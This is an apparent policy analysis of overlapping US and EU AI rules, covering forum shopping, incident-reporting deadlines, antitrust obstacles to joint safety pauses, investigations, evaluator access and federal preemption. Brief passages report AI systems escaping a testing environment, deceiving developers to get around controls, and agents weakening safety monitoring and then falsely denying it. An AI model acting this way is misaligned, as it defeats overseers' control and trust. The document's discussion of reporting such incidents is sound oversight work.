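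Thresholds work less well for products such as the hiring tool. Colorado's definition of a developer has no minimum size, so the 20-person company must comply in full. An exemption would save the company more than a single national law would. But the number of people a tool can harm depends on how its customers use it. A small company whose software screens applicants for a few national retailers could wrongly reject more people than a large company with a less popular product. If the small company were exempt, those applicants would lose their explanation and their chance of a human review.

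A legislature could keep the duty and exempt small firms only from duplicate paperwork. For instance, Colorado could accept a technical file, notice or letter that a small company prepared under another state's law, if it covered the same subjects. The hiring-tool company would still have to test its software and explain its limits, and applicants in Colorado would still learn why the software had ranked them low.

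## Whether firms can shop for a lenient regulator

A company that faces several sets of rules may try forum shopping, which means choosing the place, agency or court whose rules or decisions it expects to favour it. It might move to a state with lighter rules, arrange for a different agency to supervise it, or challenge a rule in a court that it expects to be friendly. If this were easy, overlapping rules would cost companies less than they appear to, but they would also protect the public less.

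### Moving to another state

A company can choose its corporate law without moving anyone. Many Californian companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs disputes between their directors and shareholders. AI laws seldom work this way. Most apply because of where the users are, as the wording of several state laws makes clear:

- California's SB 243 covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to "a user in the state".
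- Illinois's restrictions on AI therapy cover services offered "to the public in this State".
- Texas's AI act covers anyone who does business in Texas or whose product Texans use, as well as anyone who develops or deploys AI there.

The frontier-model laws also apply regardless of where a company has its head office. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it used in training. If the San Francisco company moved to Austin but kept its Californian customers, it would still have to follow California's rules on chatbots and frontier models.

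To escape a state's rules, a company usually has to give up its customers there. Some therapy apps stopped serving people in Illinois after the state restricted AI therapy in 2025. A small company can give up a small market, but a frontier developer would find it very expensive to stop serving California.

Companies still talk about leaving. In 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill on frontier models, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that this made no sense because the bill would also apply to companies based elsewhere. The governor vetoed it, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest models whether or not their use was risky. A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's plan to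 restructure. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. In October 2025, the state's attorney general accepted the restructuring in return for several promises, including one to stay in California.

Although that dispute was about the company's charitable assets rather than an AI law, it shows why a threat to leave can matter even if moving would not change a company's duties. If the company left, California could still regulate its products but would lose jobs and tax revenue, so legislators there have a reason to take the threat seriously.

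### When banks choose their regulator

American banks can choose their regulator by getting a charter from either a state or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. A state bank answers to its state's supervisor and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Examiners rate every bank from 1, the best, to 5. A rating of 3 or worse brings more frequent examinations and often higher fees.

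It is hard to tell whether some examiners are more lenient, because a weak bank may choose a lenient one. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by studying state banks, many of which state and federal examiners have taken turns examining since the mid-1990s, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on the bank's health, so the researchers could compare how the two examiners applied the same rules to the same bank.

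From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades at these banks and state examiners made 38%. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%. State examiners made more of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

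Banks that federal examiners had rated much more harshly than state examiners did were more likely to get into serious trouble later, which is some evidence that the stricter ratings were more accurate. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between the two ratings was associated with about a 40% higher likelihood of trouble. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the link may not be causal. State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their departments were short of money and skilled staff. The researchers found no sign that examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of a job there.

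State and federal supervisors both examined these banks in every cycle before the rotation began. Once they took turns, the banks' ratings improved and their expenses fell, compared with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. The reform was meant to cut red tape and apparently did, but it also left the more lenient examiner in sole charge half the time. States that accept each other's AI paperwork would run a similar risk if they also accepted each other's judgement of whether a model is safe.

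The banks in that study could not choose who examined them next, but a bank can replace its whole set of regulators by changing its charter. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, studied banks that did this in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014), using ratings from 1993 to 2012. Among banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two-thirds of the national banks and half of the state banks that switched.

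Regulators are supposed to turn away unsafe banks, so perhaps only the healthiest could switch. To allow for this, Rezende used differences in the fees regulators would charge banks of different sizes. Those fees affect a bank's decision to switch but, he argues, not its safety. The effect on ratings remained large. Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same rating, which suggests their new ratings were too generous.

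Colonial Bank moved from a state to a national charter in 2003. In 2008, while the OCC was preparing to lower its rating, the bank moved back to a state charter. It failed the next year. A regulator can also give a generous rating without intending a favour. Rezende also describes a bank whose new regulator said it had not known about problems the old one was dealing with.

An earlier study, Rosen's *Switching primary federal regulators* (2005), was more favourable to letting banks choose their regulator. It counted 2,298 switches between 1977 and 2003, and found that 10.8% of banks had left their regulator at least once. Excluding switches that followed mergers, a typical bank's return on assets rose by about a tenth relative to similar banks between the year before a switch and five years after it, with no increase in its risk of failure. Rosen concluded that regulators were mostly competing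 by being more useful. Some banks do seem to want better service, as a Richmond Fed article says that small banks have moved to state charters since the financial crisis partly because state regulators are easier to reach.

Rosen's data end before the crisis that began in 2007, when many hidden risks turned into failures. Rezende's data include the crisis, and he did more to separate the effect of switching regulators from existing differences between banks that switch and banks that don't. His findings are therefore the better guide to whether letting banks choose their regulator weakens supervision, although Rosen's are a reminder that a regulator can attract firms without being lax.

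Bank regulators compete partly because they are funded by fees from the banks they supervise. Rosen reports that New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue when JPMorgan Chase took a national charter after a merger in 2004. New York will also charge large frontier developers for the cost of its AI law, but a developer can't stop paying by getting a charter in Utah.

AI developers have more choice over the outside auditors that Illinois's frontier law and the FRONTIER Act would make them hire. An auditor that wants to keep its client has the same reason to be lenient as a bank regulator that wants to keep its fees. Legislators could reduce this risk by having a public body assign the auditors, or by making developers change auditors regularly.

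### Europe's lead authorities

Under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, a company's location decides which authority leads its regulation. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that the lead authority is the one in the country of the company's "main establishment", which is usually where it has its central administration or where it decides why and how to process personal data. The lead authority runs investigations that concern people in several countries.

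Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU privacy regulator for all five. The commission had settled 83% of the cross-border complaints it received by "amicable resolution" instead of enforcement, according to The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023).

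Authorities in other countries can object to the lead authority's draft decisions, and a board of all the national authorities can overrule it. According to Hunton's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations*, Ireland proposed in December 2020 to fine WhatsApp €30–50 million for telling people too little about how it used their data. Eight other authorities objected. The board then told Ireland to raise the fine, and Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Summary of Decision* (2022).

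The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, calls Ireland a bottleneck. ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) counted only eight final Irish decisions in big investigations in almost five years. It found that the board had overruled Ireland and demanded tougher action in 67% of Ireland's investigation decisions. The first press reports gave 75%, but with so few cases, a small correction changes the percentage a lot.

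Ireland's regulator has blamed the procedure for some of the delay. For example, it said a simple complaint by an Irish citizen about a German company took more than three years to resolve. By the end of 2022, the regulator had concluded 71% of the 1,205 cross-border complaints it had received as lead authority, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2022*.

Open conflict has since faded. Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* notes that the board issued no binding decisions on disputes in 2024 or 2025, although national authorities reached 572 final decisions through the shared procedure in 2025 alone. The board takes this as a sign of growing agreement, but it could also mean that the other authorities have grown tired of objecting.

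Google and Meta opened their Dublin headquarters years before the GDPR existed, and low corporate tax was a large attraction, so none of this proves that they went to Ireland for lenient privacy enforcement. But the rule gave one country's regulator great influence over companies that mattered to that country's economy. If American states let a developer file its safety plan only in its home state, they would create a similar arrangement and would need something like the European board, so that New York could object if California was too lenient with its largest employers.

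### Whether choice can improve regulation

Some economists welcome forum shopping because it weakens regulators who abuse their power. In *The efficiency of regulatory arbitrage* (2019), Tarko and Farrant ask whether this improves the rules overall. Like Parisi and colleagues, they distinguish firms that need every agency's approval from firms that need only one agency's approval and can choose which agency to ask.

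Suppose an agency can sell either one exclusive licence worth $100 million or ten licences worth $10 million each, and that enforcing its policy costs $2 million per licensed firm. If no other agency can interfere, it earns $98 million from the single licence but only $80 million from the ten, so it creates a monopoly.

If a second agency can license competitors, a $100 million monopoly would tempt many firms to apply there, so the favoured firm might have only a 30% chance of keeping its monopoly and pay at most $30 million for it. Ten firms with smaller privileges might each have a 90% chance of keeping them and pay $9 million. The first agency now earns $28 million from one licence but $70 million from ten, so it opens the market.

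Tarko and Farrant model competition between regulators in three versions. Without a rival agency, regulators favour a single firm. If a rival has a strong enough incentive to stop cooperating, the market opens completely. In the version they find most realistic, regulators let in more than one firm but still sell some favours. The formulas are only illustrative, because they add two probabilities that should be multiplied, and the total can exceed 100%. Multiplying them gives the same general pattern.

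Tarko and Farrant argue that letting firms choose their regulator limits favouritism but doesn't produce efficient rules. Agencies can agree among themselves to keep selling favours, and firms can lobby over which agency gets which job. In 2008, for example, Congress moved catfish inspection from the FDA to the stricter Department of Agriculture, largely to protect American producers from Vietnamese imports. Tarko and Farrant add that large firms can shop for a regulator more easily, because comparing regulators takes time and expertise. Forum shopping could therefore help incumbents even where every firm that does it gets lighter rules.

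The evidence for forum shopping is less rigorous than the theory. The number of restrictions in federal regulations rose from about 340,000 in 1970 to more than a million in 2014, yet an index of economic freedom rated American business as less regulated in 2014 than in 1970. Tarko and Farrant think forum shopping is the most plausible explanation, along with governments' need for revenue. But the index relies partly on opinion surveys, and they concede that the comparison is not entirely convincing by itself.

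Their hopeful case depends on one regulator's approval protecting a firm from the others. State AI laws don't offer that protection, because a chatbot that is lawful in Utah can still be illegal in Illinois. Companies have more choice at the edge of a federal agency's powers. For instance, a developer that markets a chatbot for stress relief may avoid the FDA review it would face if it claimed to treat depression. The FTC could still pursue the developer for misleading claims.

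### Testing schemes in Utah and Texas

States can also compete by relaxing their rules. Utah and Texas run regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under supervision while the state suspends or softens some requirements. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates a separate agreement with each company, which can reduce penalties or allow time to fix a violation. In January 2026 it announced a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic, a health company, renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Texas's sandbox began that month under the state's AI act and allows tests of up to 36 months. Texas officials cannot waive the act's bans, such as the one on AI intended to discriminate unlawfully.

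A sandbox gives a company a reason to choose one state over another for its first trial, but the advantage applies only within that state. Utah cannot excuse Doctronic from California's medical rules or from federal law. A sandbox is also more transparent than a bank's change of charter, because the state decides in advance which rules to relax and can collect evidence on what happens.

The European Union's AI Act has sandboxes too, and companies may gain more from shopping among them. A product that complies with the Act can be sold in all 27 member countries, so advice from one national regulator could help a company in all of them. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that differences between national schemes could lead to "sandbox arbitrage" and wants the Commission to coordinate them. The incentive is limited because these sandboxes cannot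 relax the Act's rules, and taking part does not create a presumption that a product complies.

Ahern finds little research on whether sandboxes work, even in finance, where regulators have used them since 2016. Countries that opened one attracted more investment in financial technology. That fits the view that sandboxes help states compete for companies, but it doesn't show whether customers were safer or worse off.

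### Choosing a court

A company that wants to overturn a state AI law has a limited choice of court. It generally can't sue the state itself in federal court, so it sues the official who enforces the law, usually the attorney general. Courts in other states often have no power over that official. xAI, the most active challenger, has gone to federal court in each state whose law it opposes, starting with California in December 2025 over a law on disclosing training data, then Colorado in April 2026 and Minnesota in July.

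Firms still have some choice of court. xAI could have sued in state court, and a company that objects to similar laws in several states can sue first where it expects the most sympathetic judges. A win there would not bind courts in the rest of the country, but it could persuade them and discourage other legislatures from passing similar laws. In xAI's cases, the Colorado court paused enforcement and the Minnesota court refused to, but three cases about very different laws are too few to show whether the choice of court made any difference.

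Challengers to a federal rule can usually sue the agency where they are based, where the agency is or where the dispute arose. A national rulebook would therefore remove the differences between state laws but give companies more courts to choose from when challenging the rules. A developer in Texas could sue there, and the decision might affect the rule for the whole country.

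## Whether overlap slows cooperation on safety

Companies and governments cooperate on AI safety in four main ways. A developer can report an incident to the authorities, warn other developers about a danger, agree with them on a precaution, or let outsiders examine its models. Overlapping AI rules mostly just duplicate work. If they formed an anticommons, some of this cooperation would fail because too many bodies could stop it. The rule most likely to block a joint precaution is the Sherman Act, a general federal antitrust law from 1890.

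### Incident deadlines

Several incident rules concern a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The table compares four sets of rules on serious incidents.

| Rule | Recipient | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Office of Emergency Services | Harm from a catastrophic risk; theft of weights or loss of control, if someone is hurt or killed; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a higher catastrophic risk | 15 days |
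| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A list that closely follows California's | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The same kinds of incident, but theft and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

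California's deadline is in the section of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, gives New York's. The EU's AI Act only requires a report "without undue delay". The number of days comes from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

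California and the federal bill also set a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The injury condition in California's law excludes some alarming events. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued for the FRONTIER Act in a press release from Representative Obernolte's office. She cited an advanced AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. California would not count such an escape as a reportable loss of control unless it hurt someone, though it might count if the model had deceived its developer. The July House text would count it whether or not it involved injury or deception.

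Congress could create overlap on its own. Another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give developers seven days to report. It directs officials to minimise duplication, but if both bills passed unchanged, federal law would set two reporting deadlines.

### A stolen model

Suppose the San Francisco company is large enough for all these rules to apply, sells its model in Europe, and has signed the EU's code. Suppose also that the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules are in force and have not displaced the state laws. In March 2027, someone steals the model's weights.

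| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9 a.m. | The company discovers the theft |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Federal report on the theft due |
| Saturday 6 March | European report on the theft due |
| Friday 12 March, 9 a.m. | The company learns that the thieves used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, that a patient died as a result, and that they are threatening other hospitals |
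| Saturday 13 March, 9 a.m. | Warning to law enforcement due |
| Monday 15 March, 9 a.m. | New York report due |
| Saturday 27 March | California report due |

The company has to contact five authorities, and Illinois's law would probably add a sixth. It would also have to update its federal and European reports after the death. None of these rules makes it wait for a reply before it warns hospitals, blocks the thieves' accounts or repairs its security, so the overlap duplicates work but doesn't block the response.

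A company can fairly easily reuse the text of one incident report in another. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, lists the same four items for New York. The federal list is nearly identical, although the Under Secretary could add to it.

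Deciding when each duty begins is harder. On 1 March the company's lawyers would have to work out that the theft is reportable to the federal government and the EU but not yet to California or New York, and they would need answers from the engineers who are trying to contain it. If each of five reports took the head of security three hours, the total would be 15 hours, or about two working days, in the same fortnight as the response to the theft. New York and California could avoid most of this work by accepting the federal report, which both laws allow.

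The different lists also have a benefit here, because the federal rules make cooperation possible by covering something the two state laws miss. If only the state laws applied, the company would not have to tell any official about the theft until the patient had died. The federal report would arrive eight days before the company learned of the death, in time for officials to warn hospitals.

### Reports of cyberattacks

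Companies have faced overlapping requirements to report cyberattacks for years, so cybersecurity is the closest guide to what AI developers can expect. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), the Department of Homeland Security counted 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, of which 45 were in force under 22 agencies and seven were proposed. The department recommended that agencies adopt a common definition of a reportable incident, a common deadline and a common form.

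Some of the requirements were inconsistent as well as redundant. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission required listed companies to tell investors about a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding it was material. The US Attorney General could delay the announcement only for reasons of national security or public safety. A company that wanted to keep quiet until it had shut the attackers out could not satisfy the rule by sending a confidential report to another agency.

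Congress had already tried to simplify incident reporting with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Under the act, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, was to write a single rule requiring power companies, hospitals and other essential services to report a serious attack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. A company could skip the report if it had already sent similar information to another agency just as quickly, but only if that agency had agreed to share it with CISA. CISA might therefore need a separate agreement with each of the 22 agencies involved.

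The rule is still not in force. CISA proposed it in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline to finish it, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Many commenters had asked for the proposal to align more closely with other federal rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into this, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

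Companies were still complaining that autumn. A panel held by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, heard that one attack on a utility could require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, says an earlier panel heard the same thing. These complaints are good evidence of wasted effort, but they don't show that having several forms to fill in made companies report less or repair their systems more slowly.

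The delay to the single rule has done clearer harm. More than four and a half years after Congress passed CIRCIA, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else. If Congress had cancelled the older requirements in 2022 in favor of the new one, many companies would have had no federal duty to report an attack in the meantime.

CISA improved its voluntary form much faster. Since November 2026, CISA has used the form to ask whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. The form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, which security staff already use, to describe attackers' behaviour. CISA says this will help it spot when apparently separate incidents belong to one campaign. AI regulators could agree on similar terms for describing a model's escape or deception without waiting for Congress.

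### Warnings between rivals

Reporting an incident to a regulator doesn't warn other developers. California exempts the reports from public records requests. State legislators and the governor may see them, but possibly with passages removed to protect trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies, and the FRONTIER Act would start a similar one in 2028. A developer with the same security weakness as the San Francisco company could wait months to hear about the incident, unless that company told it directly.

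Competitors who share information have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps it.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this uncertainty may deter joint safety tests and shared warnings even when they would clearly do good. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked federal antitrust agencies for safe harbours, meaning published conditions under which companies can cooperate without fear of an antitrust case. Its *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* mention Project Glasswing,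 in which Anthropic gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others early access to its Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. The comments quote antitrust experts who think even this risked violating the Sherman Act.

Companies have shared safety information despite this understandable fear. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed that year to exchange information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Project Glasswing went ahead too. A warning about a security flaw doesn't raise prices or keep a product off the market, so a court would have little reason to object to it. Company lawyers may still have blocked some smaller exchanges, and outsiders would not hear of them.

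Congress could remove the doubt as it did for cybersecurity, where a 2015 federal law lets companies share information about threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call reported that the draft AI bill of June 2026 would have extended that law through fiscal 2035, at a time when political objections to CISA were helping to hold up a long-term renewal. The exemption would probably cover a warning that hackers were stealing model weights. It would be harder to apply to a warning that a certain training method makes models deceptive, because no attacker is involved.

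### Agreements to slow down

Antitrust law is a much bigger obstacle when companies want to agree to hold something back. Suppose two developers have each found a fault that would take a month to fix. Pausing for that month costs a developer $50 million in delayed sales, and fixing the fault saves it $100 million in later damage. But if one pauses while the other carries on, $300 million of business moves to the one that carried on. This table shows what one developer gains or loses compared with neither pausing:

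| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | +$50 million | −$250 million |
| Developer carries on | +$300 million | $0 |

Each firm earns more by carrying on, whatever its rival does, so neither pauses. Both would be $50 million better off if they could promise each other to pause, and the public might be safer too. But their customers would wait a month for a better product, and antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to supply less.

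On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the whole industry to cooperate in slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals that day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that a deal to develop AI more slowly gives subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

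The subscribers complain that the companies replaced individual responsibility with "collective restraint". They don't object if a company slows down by itself or if companies ask Congress or the White House to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The staff also asked for government support in that statement, so it is rather weak evidence of a private deal.

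The subscribers will have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that showing that competitors behaved alike isn't enough. Three executives who publicly agree with a rival's essay have not obviously promised that rival anything. If the companies did make a deal, though, a safety motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court answered that the law doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

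Amodei foresaw the problem and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. He also wanted the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. Huamani reports that Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. They were probably both right, but about different kinds of cooperation. Under existing law, developers can test each other's models or publish their safety methods, and any of them can pause alone, as OpenAI did with its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A waiver would make a real difference if rivals wanted to make a binding promise to each other to delay their models.

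In *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. In an earlier round of the Chamber's *The Prompt*, several of the panel wanted safe harbours for business collaborations restored. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on such collaborations in December 2024 and began asking for comments on new ones in February 2026. Lawfare describes a similar option, in which the agencies would say that they will judge honest safety research under the rule of reason.

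A 1969 case gives some reason to be wary of an antitrust exemption. The Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls. The carmakers had described their arrangement, which let them share patents on the equipment for free, as cooperation against smog. They settled without admitting the charge. AI companies with a broad exemption could likewise agree to delay an expensive safeguard and describe the agreement as a common standard.

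Overlap does weaken guidance, because the Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private customers can all bring antitrust cases. If the Justice Department approved a joint pause, its approval would bind only the department, and subscribers could still sue for three times their losses. This resembles Heller's complaint about telephone regulators, since many parties can object and no single agency can give final approval. Congress could give it by passing an exemption that also covered private and state cases.

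State governments may also be able to help. Under a doctrine dating from 1943, federal antitrust law doesn't apply to conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. California could in principle authorise and supervise a safety agreement between the developers based there, even if the federal government refused a waiver. Other states might still object under their own antitrust laws, and nobody has tried this with AI. A regulator that could order every developer to take the same precaution would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey an order haven't made an agreement with each other.

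### Investigations and candour

In autumn 2026 the federal government and the states were both investigating AI companies' safety claims. The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

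Pressure like this can make a company say less. The law on deception mostly punishes false or misleading statements, so a company that makes few claims about safety gives investigators fewer statements to challenge. A frank account of a failure can also become evidence later. Under SB 53, California's attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass an incident report to the federal government or another state agency, so the San Francisco company's lawyers would have to write its report to California as if the FTC might read it.

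Investigators can also uncover information that a company would not volunteer. The FTC can demand internal documents, and a lawsuit can eventually make them public. Minnesota's case against tobacco companies ended in 1998 with a settlement that opened millions of pages of their files, but the public learned of the contents decades late.

OpenAI kept publishing accounts of its agents' misbehavior despite the pressure. By 16 October it had described 19 cases, Fortune reported. Four days later, after the eight states had sued, it described two more in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News. One of those agents had then falsely denied doing so. This is some evidence that investigations don't stop companies from disclosing safety problems, but it concerns one company over a few weeks, and outsiders can't tell what OpenAI left out.

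Disclosure laws and deception laws can also support each other. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so staying silent is no longer their safest option, and the FTC can act if what they publish is misleading. A company subject to only one of these laws could more easily stay vague or exaggerate.

The main conflict is between collecting reports and punishing people for what they report. American aviation handles this with two agencies. Pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which cannot discipline them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported within ten days. CIRCIA similarly restricts regulators from punishing a company based on what it reports to CISA. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and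 could also sue under the act.

A single national regulator would not solve this problem by itself. If one office both collected reports and imposed fines, developers would have a strong reason to be guarded with it. Reports could be more candid if one agency collected them and another imposed fines, as long as the law limited what the first could pass to the second.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators gained more access to AI companies that autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our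 first phase of embedded assessments*. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope with each, can redact confidential information and can ask for delays.

No regulator had to approve these arrangements, and the FTC's investigation didn't prevent them. The investigation may even have encouraged them, because a company under suspicion gains more from a credible outsider's report. The clearest case in 2026 of a rule that could keep people away from safety work remains the June export-control order, which a single department issued under a single law and which shut Anthropic's foreign staff out of two models.

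Voluntary access is weak because a company can end it. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that California's law doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation if they report a danger or help a government investigation. An evaluator that went to the state could lose its contract. This gap is in a single law, and California could close it on its own.

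The FRONTIER Act would require companies to give auditors and verification organisations access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, including documents redacted for the public. A verification organisation would also have to describe any important limit on what it could see. California and New York require a large developer only to say how far outside evaluators took part, so the federal law would add a right of access that those states lack.

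Several teams of evaluators can catch more faults than one, but each team with access to an unreleased model increases the risk that it will leak. If each team had a 1% chance of causing a serious leak in a year, and these risks were independent, five teams would create a 4.9% chance of at least one. The federal bill would let developers make auditors work on the premises and restrict their notes and copies, which should lower the risk. Illinois could lower it further by accepting the federal audit where it covers the same questions, so that the company wouldn't have to let in a second team.

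## What federal preemption would change

Congress could end most of the overlap between states by preempting their AI laws. Republican leaders and the White House have tried several times since May 2025, but no attempt has become law, so the effects of preemption on AI can't yet be measured. Other fields do have long records. Federal law has overridden state law on mortgages and cars, and has mostly left data breaches to the states.

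### The attempts so far

| Date | Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | No enforcement of most of them for ten years | The House passed it; the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 to 1 |
| November–December 2025 | Similar language for the yearly defence bill | No enforcement | Congress left it out |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits against them and a threat to withhold money | In force |
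| 20 March 2026 | White House framework | A request that Congress bar states from regulating AI development | No legal force |
| 4 June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | No state laws on model development for three years | Never passed; its authors moved on to the FRONTIER Act in July |

The moratorium was the broadest preemption proposal. The House text would have stopped states and cities from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". It defined automated decision systems to include almost any statistical tool whose score or recommendation strongly influences a human decision, so it could have blocked enforcement of a credit-scoring law that never mentioned AI. It made exceptions for laws that treat AI like any other technology.

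The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, partly because budget bills may contain only budget measures. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and moved to delete the whole provision, and even Cruz voted with her. The 99 votes for deletion exaggerate the opposition, since some of those senators had wanted a ban until the deal collapsed. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were offering colleagues new language with the same aim.

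The two 2026 proposals were narrower. Under the March framework, Congress would override state laws that conflict with the administration's approach. It would also protect children, free speech and intellectual property. The June draft would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Leading members of both parties attacked the draft within days.

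The draft's bar on state AI development laws would have displaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which are the most consistent state rules since they already require nearly the same documents. It would probably have left alone the laws on therapy chatbots, which are among the least consistent because the same product can be lawful in Utah and unlawful in Illinois. This approach makes sense if the aim is to stop a state from changing how companies train models, but it would do little for a company that sells AI products in fifty states.

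### What an executive order can do to state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can't repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. For example, President George W. Bush told state courts by memorandum to review the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court required. Texas refused because its own procedural rules barred another review, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the president could not override those rules by himself.

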